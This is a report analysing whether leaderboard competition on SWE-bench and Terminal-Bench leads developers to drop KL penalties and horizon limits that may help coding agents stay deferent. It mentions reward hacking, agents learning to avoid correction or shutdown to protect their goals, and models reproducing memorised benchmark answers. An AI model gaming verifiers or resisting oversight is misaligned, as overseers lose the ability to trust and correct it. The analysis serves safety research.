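# Do Coding-Agent Leaderboards Push Developers to Drop Costly Training Constraints?

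## Agent benchmarks, outcome reward and the constraints in question

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. It reads files, runs commands, checks the output and continues until it determines that the task is done or runs out of time. The companies that build these models compare them publicly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A new model's announcement usually opens with a few of these results, called headline scores. Many of the headline scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which both count finished tasks.

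A developer who wants a higher score can train the model on similar tasks and reward it for finishing them. Some training constraints may get in the way, including two that could help keep an agent under human control: a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, and limits on how long or how far ahead the agent learns to act. Competition over headline scores may lead developers to drop these constraints, but this is hard to check. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training data behind the strongest terminal agents are largely undisclosed, and closed developers disclose little about the rest of their training either. Most of the direct evidence comes from research reports and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

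### How the two benchmarks mark a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its tasks from past changes to open-source software on GitHub. Users of the site report bugs or request features in "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as intended. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, for which the human fix averages about 33 lines. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average, and has to write its own change.

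OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a subset of 500 tasks screened by professional programmers, explains how solutions are graded. An agent's change must pass two groups of tests that the agent doesn't see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is in, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch changes that break something else. One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that expression and checks the result. The task counts as solved only if this test and the pass-to-pass tests all pass, and there is no partial credit.

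Terminal-Bench, first released in May 2025, covers a wider range of work. Its tasks take place in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Tasks in the first release included building the Linux kernel from source code and fitting curves to the peaks of a light spectrum. Pi and colleagues describe each task as having a plain-language instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. In a simple example from the Terminal-Bench tutorial for task writers, the agent must create a pair of SSH keys, which are files used to log in to a remote machine. The tests check only that the files exist and have the correct permissions, so the agent can use any commands to create them.

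Terminal-Bench tasks are also marked all or nothing. According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a public implementation of the second version, the agent has a single attempt at each task and passes only if every test succeeds. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that percentage for a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, time limits and instructions, because a different harness can change the result. Both benchmarks have flaws and have gone through revisions; Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". In both, each task comes with a verifier, a program that checks the state of the files when the agent has finished and decides whether the task counts as solved.

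### From marking to training

Developers can also use a verifier to train a model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides the later training of language models into three types. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. In preference tuning, a learned model of what people like scores its output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as a unit test does the scoring instead. The reward is an outcome reward if it depends only on whether the finished task passes, not on how the model did it.

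Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail for an agent that the company and its partner Agentica trained from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. In each round, the model attempted 64 software tasks eight times each, in 512 separate containers. In each attempt, it searched the code, edited files and ran commands until it submitted its work or hit a limit on steps, time or text. The verifier then ran a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The attempt earned 1 if all of them passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

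DeepSWE's method compares eight attempts at the same task, setting each attempt's mark against the average of the other seven. If two of the eight pass, each passing attempt is about 0.86 above the average of the others (1/7), and each failing attempt is about 0.29 below it (2/7). The training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. After 200 such steps, the agent's single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. When all eight attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this weakness.

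The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a pass credits every step the agent took. In Together AI's example, an agent may find a correct fix within ten steps, fail to notice, and go on to alter random files. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix, and enough of this can make a training run collapse. The team excluded from the update any attempt that ran into a limit, so that only work the agent had deliberately submitted could earn a reward. Reward hacking, which is passing the verifier without doing what the task intended, exploits the same weakness, because it receives the same reward of 1 as honest work.

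The same agent task can be used for evaluation or for training. Harbor's *Task Structure*, the manual for a framework that came out of the Terminal-Bench project, requires the test script to write its result to a "reward" file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers can average these rewards over a benchmark to get a score, or use them to update a model during training. The Terminal-Bench team had listed training agents "someday" among its aims at launch, but according to Harbor's *Motivation* page, it was surprised to find people already using the benchmark for reinforcement learning. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) reported that virtually every frontier laboratory had used Terminal-Bench by November 2025, and they offered Harbor as a tool for improving agents as well as evaluating them. This wide use doesn't show that any particular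 laboratory trained on the benchmark's own tasks.

A developer can train for a benchmark without using any of its questions. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 training examples alongside SWE-bench, all from 37 projects that do not appear in the test, and the DeepSWE team removed from its training set every problem that came from a SWE-bench Verified project. Pi and colleagues recast existing mathematics and programming problems in Terminal-Bench's format and had a language model invent further tasks. Models trained to imitate recorded attempts at these tasks did far better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the largest model rising from 3.4% to 27.4%. The training involved no reinforcement learning, so the gain is not evidence about outcome reward, but it does show how much a developer can raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark's.

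The historical starting point is *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from Meta and ran no tests during training. It drew on millions of pull requests, most of which had no ready-made environment for running the code, so the reward was based on comparing text. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a standard text-comparison routine scored each proposed change between 0 and 1 by its similarity to the human programmer's change. A badly formatted answer got −1. A sound fix written in an unusual way would presumably have scored poorly. Even so, the resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the training objective kept its penalty for drift.

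Test results have since replaced resemblance as the basis for reward. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) reward bug repairs according to tests. The paper, which has the same lead author as SWE-RL, calls SWE-RL the first open method of its kind and lists DeepSWE, Kimi K2 and several other open models as its successors. By October 2026, Xu and colleagues were calling the all-tests-must-pass reward a "standard recipe". When they rewarded the agent for the fraction of tests passed instead, training collapsed. A scheme that gave more weight to tests few attempts pass, and some credit for good intermediate work, reached 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% for the plain 0-or-1 reward.

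Training has also grown in scale. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder was trained across 20,000 environments in parallel. Its only comment on closed systems is a general one, that OpenAI and Anthropic have emphasised preference-based tuning and reinforcement learning for both usefulness and safety. The open record makes it plausible that both companies rely heavily on outcome reward for coding, but the survey's comment does not establish this.

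### Deference and the two constraints

Deference is an agent's readiness to stop, ask or accept correction when people want it to. It is close to what the safety literature calls corrigibility, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines as openness to correction, modification or shutdown by authorised humans. The same work distinguishes corrigibility, which means yielding to people with a legitimate claim to direct the agent, from submissiveness, which means following any instruction, even a malicious one. The marking schemes above reward neither. An agent that stops partway through a SWE-bench task to ask which of two behaviours the user would prefer gets no answer, and it fails unless its code already passes. Any deference agents have must therefore come from elsewhere in their training and persist when they are trained to pass tests, though this does not prove that outcome reward makes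 them less deferent in ordinary use.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty might help deference survive training. It is a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains such restraints as a guard against over-optimization, in which a model learns so much from one reward that it gets worse at other things. If the reference policy already tends to stop when told and to ask before it deletes anything, the penalty also discourages the model from unlearning those habits. This protection is indirect, because the penalty applies to every kind of drift and can't preserve habits the reference policy lacks. It also discourages new and better ways of solving problems, which may lower the score. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports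 that in TMax, a terminal agent his team trained, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omitted it. However, the software-repair agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) learned from an outcome reward with the penalty still in place.

A horizon limit restricts an agent's training in time. The simplest form caps the length of an episode, as in *Explore More, Drift Less*, where the agent had at most 80 turns per repair task. A stricter form limits how far ahead the consequences of an action count toward its reward. The extreme case is myopic training, which does not reinforce an action for its effects on later steps at all. The argument that such limits support deference rests more on reasoning than on experiments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that a sufficiently capable agent may have reason to protect its goals from interference, since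 being corrected or switched off would keep it from reaching them. An agent that has only earned reward over short stretches has had less occasion to learn, for example, that avoiding an interruption now brings reward two hundred steps later. It is easier to see how these limits could lower benchmark scores, since an agent cannot learn from finishing a task that takes longer than its episodes allow, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 deliberately added longer-running tasks. But a cap on episode length also saves computing time, so neither adopting nor relaxing one shows whether the developer was thinking about safety.

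### A test for displacement

Displacement is the removal or weakening of a training constraint because it cost score in competition with rivals. That is a claim about causes, and a model that has a high score and no KL penalty does not establish it. Four things have to be true together:

1. The developer was using the constraint, or had seriously planned to.
2. The constraint lowered a headline score.
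3. The developer removed or weakened it.
4. Competition over scores was the reason.

A laboratory that copies a published recipe with no KL penalty may never have had one to remove. Removal is often the easiest part to establish for open-weight models, because their developers tend to describe what they did. Showing that a constraint lowers the benchmark score requires results from the benchmark itself, ideally from two training runs that differ only in the constraint. The TMax finding concerns training reward, which does not necessarily track published results. Motive is much harder to establish, because developers seldom explain why they left something out and may have several reasons when they do. In that case, the question is whether they would have kept the constraint if no rival had been close.

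A hypothetical company, Larkfield, trained last year's coding agent with a KL penalty. For this year's model, its engineers run a small comparison and get 61% on SWE-bench Verified with the penalty and 64% without it. Larkfield drops the penalty and puts the 64% at the top of its announcement. Its managers had already decided to drop the penalty a month before the comparison, because computing it meant running a second copy of the model, the reference policy, alongside the one in training, and the new model was too large for both to fit on the company's chips at full scale. They would have made the same decision without any competitors, so this is not a case of displacement, though it would look like one to an outsider. If both copies had fit, and the managers had dropped the penalty only after a rival announced 63%, it would have been displacement, even with the same two training runs and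 the same announcement.

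## How competition for rank becomes a reason to train for the score

Competition can lead a developer to drop a training constraint only if a higher score brings something the developer values more. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when developers gain enough from a higher score to justify "benchmaxxing". This is extra training that raises a benchmark score without making the model much better at anything else. The paper doesn't treat it as cheating, since language-model benchmarks typically supply only the test and leave the training data to the developer, whereas older machine-learning benchmarks came with a fixed training set.

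### The game

Each developer starts with a model of a certain general capability, θ. The developers know each other's capabilities, but the benchmark's designer does not. Each developer then chooses an amount of benchmark-specific effort, e, such as a number of training steps on tasks like those in the test. Capability and effort together determine the model's score, v(θ, e). The leaderboard ranks the models by score, and each rank brings a reward, R, which stands for the users and attention that come with a high position. The developer's payoff is:

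payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. The score has no value in itself. A developer whose model climbs from 60% to 70% without passing a rival has spent money for nothing.

Chen and colleagues make a few assumptions about the shapes of these curves. Each further unit of effort takes at least as many resources as the one before and adds no more to the score. A more capable model scores higher for the same effort, and catching up gets no easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. They tested the assumptions about scores by training five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, using size as a proxy for capability, and the results fitted those assumptions well.

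They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They considered only equilibria in which each developer settles on one definite level of effort. They prove that if such an equilibrium exists, no developer does any benchmark-specific training and the ranking follows capability. The argument starts with the developer in last place, which gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it makes none. The developer above it can then stay ahead without effort, so it makes none either, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the leader.

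This peaceful outcome lasts only if no developer would profit from passing the model directly above its own. If overtaking costs less than the difference in reward between the two ranks, some developer will do it, and the game has no equilibrium. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers are generally in this position on current benchmarks. They expect the problem to be worst where scores are close together, as on old benchmarks that most models have nearly mastered and new ones that almost all models fail. But they did not measure what a higher rank earns or costs any real developer, so their conclusion depends on overtaking being cheap in practice.

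### A race between two developers

Two hypothetical companies, Norwell and Pinder, have coding agents that score 62% and 60% without benchmark-specific training. First place is worth $10 million more than second. Adding x points through training costs $0.3x² million, so one point costs $0.3 million and five points cost $7.5 million. Scores come in whole points, and a tie goes to Norwell because it has the better model. The companies take turns, each choosing the most profitable score given the other's latest score.

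| Turn | Company that moves | Points added by training | Cost ($ million) | Norwell's score | Pinder's score | Mover's payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0 | 62 | 60 | |
| 1 | Pinder | 3 | 2.7 | 62 | 63 | 7.3 |
| 2 | Norwell | 1 | 0.3 | 63 | 63 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Pinder | 4 | 4.8 | 63 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 4 | Norwell | 2 | 1.2 | 64 | 64 | 8.8 |
| 5 | Pinder | 5 | 7.5 | 64 | 65 | 2.5 |
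| 6 | Norwell | 3 | 2.7 | 65 | 65 | 7.3 |
| 7 | Pinder | 0 | 0 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| 8 | Norwell | 0 | 0 | 62 | 60 | 10 |

At turn 7, Pinder would need six extra points to retake the lead. These would cost $10.8 million, more than first place is worth, so Pinder stops training for the benchmark. Norwell then no longer needs its extra training and stops too. Both companies are back at the start, where Pinder can again take first place for $2.7 million. At every pair of scores in the table, at least one company would choose to change its score.

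Money spent on training can't be recovered, so the turns make most sense as successive model releases, each with its own training cost. If first place were worth only $2 million more than second, Pinder's opening move would lose money and the scores would stay at 62% and 60%.

### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called tune-before-test. The benchmark's organizers give every submitted model the same additional training on the benchmark's type of task before scoring it. This gives every model the easy gains, so a developer that wants to rank higher has to make improvements that take more effort.

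Suppose the benchmark's organisers tune both companies' agents enough to add five points to each. Norwell now scores 67% and Pinder 65%. Pinder needs 68% to take the lead, eight points above its original score. Gaining all eight through training would cost $19.2 million, but the organisers' tuning has already supplied the first five, which would have cost $7.5 million. The remaining three would cost $11.7 million, more than first place is worth, so Pinder doesn't train for them and the race doesn't start.

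The researchers estimated the size of this effect with the five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would have let one of the models pass the one ranked above it. After every model had 3,000 steps of tuning, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The researchers extrapolated the second number from fitted curves and did not train any model for that long. Much less tuning may be enough to remove the incentive. In an illustration where passing a rival is worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues calculate that about four steps of tuning would deter the most likely challenger.

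The same procedure would cost far more on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench than on Winogrande, because Winogrande questions are short and an attempt at a software task can take many steps in its own container. Companies with closed models would also have to let the organisers train those models. Another drawback, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that scores after tuning partly measure how well a model adapts, not only what it could already do.

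The way a leaderboard combines results can also make it harder to reach first place by training on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a test suite a developer would have to train on directly to put a given model on top. For BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages the scores and 22 if it ranks models by how often they beat the others. When the headline score comes from a single coding benchmark, a developer has only one kind of task to prepare for.

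### Treating a constraint as score in reserve

In Chen and colleagues' game, developers can gain points only by spending more on training. They cannot remove a KL penalty or lift a horizon limit, and extra training has no side effects on the model's behavior. The extension below is an inference from the game that Chen and colleagues did not prove.

Suppose a constraint lowers a model's score by d points. A developer that removes it gets those points back without further training. Whether this pays depends on four other quantities:

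- g, the number of points the developer needs to pass the rival above it
- C(x), the cost of gaining x points by training, which is zero when x is zero or less
- P, the prize, meaning the extra reward for the higher rank
- k, what the constraint is worth to the developer, after subtracting what it costs to run

If the developer keeps the constraint, it must spend C(g) on training to overtake. If it removes the constraint, it loses something it values at k but spends C(g − d) on training, because it has fewer points left to gain. Removal is the best choice when k + C(g − d) is smaller than both C(g) and P, the value of the higher rank.

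Suppose Pinder's 60% includes a two-point loss from a KL penalty. At turn 1, Pinder needs three more points, which would cost $2.7 million to gain by training. Without the penalty it would need only one, for $0.3 million, so it drops the penalty only if it values it at less than the $2.4 million saved. By turn 5 it needs five points, which would cost $7.5 million with the penalty, while the three it would need without the penalty would cost $2.7 million. Dropping the penalty now saves $4.8 million, twice as much as at turn 1, because the easy gains from training are gone. If Pinder values the penalty at $4 million, it keeps it at turns 1 and 3 and drops it at turn 5, although the penalty itself hasn't changed.

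If Pinder kept the penalty, it would drop out of the race at turn 7. Without the penalty, the remaining four points cost $4.8 million, so Pinder can profitably retake the lead if it values the penalty at less than $5.2 million. But if Norwell were at 67%, Pinder would need six points of training even after removing the penalty, which would cost more than the prize, so it would keep the penalty. Developers are therefore most tempted to remove the constraint when the next rank is just out of reach, and they have no such temptation when they are far behind. A leader also has no reason to remove it if no rival can profitably close the gap.

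Some constraints may not lower the score. A KL penalty can make training steadier, and if that leads to a better final model, d is negative and a developer that cares only about rank will keep the penalty.

Dropping a penalty is displacement only when k is positive, meaning the developer would otherwise have kept it. Larkfield, the company whose chips had no room for the penalty, had a negative k because it thought the penalty wasn't worth the resources needed to run it, so its decision was ordinary engineering.

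Even a positive k may be too low from everyone else's point of view. A company counts the customers it could lose and the lawsuits it could face if its agent ignores an instruction to stop. It has less reason to count harm to people who will never be its customers. Rivals can also cancel out each other's gains. If Norwell's model also has a constraint that lowers its score by two points, and both companies drop their constraints, the scores rise to 64% and 62% and Norwell still ranks first, but neither model has its constraint anymore. Both companies would have done better to keep them, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

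Tune-before-test might help here too, though nobody appears to have tried it for this purpose. If a constrained model scores lower because it has learned less from benchmark-like tasks, the organisers' tuning could teach it what it missed, and the developer would gain less by removing the constraint. Tuning would not help if the constraint makes the model worse at coding in general.

Organisers could instead make developers less sure of what the test contains. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that a benchmark with a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best overall model when the set leaves out something that matters, such as an unknown aspect of safety. The paper proposes choosing the scored tasks at random from a pool that the developer hasn't seen. A developer that thinks deference might be tested then has a reason to preserve it, even if no such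 test appears. This incentive wears off as repeated rounds reveal what is in the pool, unless the organisers keep adding new kinds of task.

### Evidence that developers respond to rank

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests whether developers improve most where they are behind. It uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site rates models separately in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, the paper compares how far a developer's old flagship model trailed the best rival in a category with how much its new flagship improved in that category.

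The coefficient was 0.48, meaning that when a developer was 10 rating points further behind in a category, its next flagship typically improved by 4.8 points more in that category, after controlling for the developer's usual progress there and field-wide changes that quarter. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. An unluckily low rating makes a model look further behind and its successor look more improved, but correcting for this noise barely changed the result. The leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the 50th shrank by 66%.

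Both results are what one would expect if developers were competing for rank, but Raman and colleagues caution that the results do not show that evaluation caused the convergence. A developer may improve most in its weak areas because those are the easiest to improve, or because customers complain about them. The researchers also split each gap into the developer's own weakness and the strength of its best rival. The catching up was associated mainly with the developer's own weakness, which fits these other explanations at least as well as it fits a race for rank. Votes on chatbot answers are also a different kind of contest from the pass-or-fail tasks of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

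Their usage data are evidence against a simple winner-takes-all market. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, 70% of the text processed went through models within 150 rating points of the LM Arena leader. Usage also spread out as the gaps between competitors narrowed. A standard measure of how many developers effectively share the traffic rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but if the same pattern holds elsewhere, developers may gain much more from getting close to the front than from moving from third place to first. A strong developer could then more easily keep a constraint that lowers its model's score by a point or two.

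Besides bringing in revenue from users, a high rank may also attract investors. Raman and colleagues cite a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), for the general claim that leaderboards can influence how developers build models.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a more direct account in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models do so well on evaluations but still make elementary mistakes in ordinary use. Developers who use reinforcement learning have to decide which tasks to train on, and he had heard that every company has a team producing new ones. Sutskever thinks those teams take inspiration from the evaluations because they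 think, "I would love our model to do really well when we release it." Patel replied that the human researchers are the ones doing the real reward hacking.

Sutskever helped build several generations of OpenAI's models, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he was passing on what he had heard and offered no data. He also described the practice as inadvertent, while the developers in Chen and colleagues' game calculate every move. This difference may not affect the result much, because if engineers pick tasks to improve launch scores, training will drift toward the benchmark whether or not anyone planned it. However, Sutskever was talking about the choice of tasks and did not suggest that anyone had removed a constraint to raise a score.

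### When the lead is smaller than the noise

Developers competing for first place on a leaderboard may be competing for a rank that doesn't reliably identify the best entry. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CodeLift, examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood on 27 February 2026. It had 173 entries, each a model together with its harness, and two of them shared the lead at 79.2%. In each of 5,000 draws, the researchers picked about 270 of the benchmark's 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the entries again on those tasks alone. The two leaders came first in roughly 30% and 29% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%.

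Xu and colleagues used the same draws to estimate that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high, equivalent to four or five tasks. This is the "winner's curse", in which the top entry has probably been lucky as well as good. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers advise developers to claim first place only if they lead by more than 0.9 points. They also grouped entries whose plausible ranks overlap, which put 13 of the 173 in the top tier. A stricter standard of proof expands that tier to as many as 29 entries.

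Developers may still compete over small differences on a public benchmark, even when luck affects the scores this much. The luck that Xu and colleagues measured comes from which 500 tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and those tasks are the same for everyone. A developer can run its model on all of them before launch, compare the result with its rivals' published scores, and know fairly well what rank it will get, even if that rank is a poor guide to which model is better. If journalists, customers and investors take the ranking at face value, luck does not weaken the incentive to compete for rank, although the effort is wasted.

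Noise weakens the incentive when it makes the outcome hard to predict, as it would on a hidden test or one where scores vary a lot from run to run. Suppose that Norwell and Pinder have equally good models, and that the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. If one company adds a point by training, its chance of first place rises from 50% to about 69%. That increase is worth $1.9 million, whereas a single point could decide the whole $10 million on a perfectly predictable test.

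With the costs used earlier, this race does reach an equilibrium. Each company trains until another point would cost as much as it is worth, which happens at about 3.3 points. By then each has spent about $3.3 million, and their chances are still even. Raman and colleagues prove a similar result for their own game. If the comparison between two developers is sensitive enough to small differences in capability, no equilibrium exists, because the one behind always gains by overtaking the other. An equilibrium exists when the comparison is less sensitive and the returns to investment diminish quickly enough.

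Pinder gains less by dropping a constraint in the noisy race, but it may still gain enough to do so. Removing one that lowers its score by two points raises its chance of winning from 50% to 84%, a gain worth $3.4 million. Pinder would therefore drop the constraint if it valued it at $3 million, but not if it valued it at $4 million.

People who read leaderboards could weaken the incentive much further by comparing tiers instead of ranks. The top tier that Xu and colleagues found includes entries at 76.8%, 2.4 points below the leaders. A leading developer could have kept a constraint that lowered its score by two points and still scored within that range, which would have made no difference to readers who treat the whole tier as a tie. Developers near the bottom of the tier could still fall out of it by losing a point or two.

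## What the benchmarks count, and how scores are inflated

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench give no partial credit, so an agent that refuses a task, stops to ask a question or points out that the instructions make no sense gets zero, the same as an agent that writes broken code.

### The cost of stopping to ask

Suppose a model would solve 80% of a benchmark's tasks if it always worked to the end, but it stops to ask the user a question on 5% of the tasks. Nobody answers, so those attempts fail. If it stops equally often on tasks it would have solved and tasks it would have failed, its score drops by 4 points, to 76%.

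Losing four points can change the ranking near the top of a leaderboard. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard with 83.4% in the company's Codex harness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was second with 83.1% in Claude Code. The benchmark has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, so the 0.3-point gap is one attempt out of 445. Both scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the gap is no evidence that GPT-5.5 was the better model. If GPT-5.5 had stopped to ask on 5% of its attempts, it would have scored about 79.2% and come third.

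The loss is smaller if the model asks mainly when it is stuck. A model that stops to ask only on tasks it would have solved 40% of the time loses two points instead of four. A developer may also be able to avoid the loss without retraining the model, by adding an instruction to the harness to finish without asking. The model could still ask questions in ordinary use. The scoring rule therefore gives developers a clear reason to prevent questions during a benchmark run, but a weaker reason to train the habit out of the model.

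Refusals have the same effect on the score. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks related to biology or cybersecurity. The evaluation company Vals AI tested it with two other Claude models taking over when it refused (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). With their help, it scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the 23 attempts out of 267 that needed help count as failures, the score falls to 79.03%, which implies that the substitutes completed 16 of the 23. The choice of how to count refusals therefore changes the score by six points.

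### SWE-bench Verified and its replacements

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches after OpenAI released it in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required code details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

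One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which label the kind of data a function expects. The tests import a new function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution fails if it uses a different one. A programmer who noticed the omission could ask a colleague what to call the function, but an agent gets zero if it asks and passes if it remembers the original fix.

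The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge and the rest were fair, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, roughly 3 points above the 80.9% record.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on the answers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some original fixes or exact details of the task text. Gemini gave the wording and the fix for one task from the task's ID alone. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. OpenAI competes on these scores, but its evidence counted against its own model as well as its rivals'. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of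 them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects. The fixes often span several files, and each task comes with written requirements as well as a description of the problem. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because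 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The benchmark's maker, Scale AI, then repaired it with another company, Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI auditors had flagged. When one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. For 141 of these 480 tasks, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions never stated.

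Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Flawed tests had lowered scores, and leaked answers had raised them. An agent has less reason to ask questions on the repaired version, because the instructions now cover what the tests check. But with so many high scores, a model that asks anyway falls further in the ranking. If Opus 5 stopped to ask on 5% of the tasks, it would score about 94.4% and fall from first to seventh.

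### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.1

Terminal-Bench has changed even more often. Its *News* page shows that Anthropic featured it in the launch of Claude 4, within days of the benchmark's first release. The dates and task counts below for the early versions come from *Agentic Coding*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the companies that support the project.

| Version | Available | Tasks | Main changes |
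|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | Mid-2026 | 74 | New and longer tasks, with the verifier in its own container |
| 4.0 | By September 2026 | 66 | Eight-hour limit for every task, 19 tasks repaired and eight removed |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | At least 62 | Changes to verifiers, going by the numbering rules |

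According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 repaired tasks that relied on outside software or websites that had since changed, tasks that allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, and tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most from the repairs, about 12 points.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order), but some agents moved by up to three places. A correction to the benchmark could therefore raise a developer's rank more than a small improvement to its model would.

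Time limits made an even larger difference. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness, largely because it worked faster in Codex. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five.

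A tight time limit can also penalize caution. An agent that double-checks its work, or reads the documentation before changing a file, has less time to finish. It would lose points even if users preferred it to work that way.

Version 3.0 was much harder, with a top score of about 34%. It also separated strong models more clearly. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. The instructions tell agents how much time they have and ask them not to look for solutions online, which Terminal-Bench describes as "surprisingly effective".

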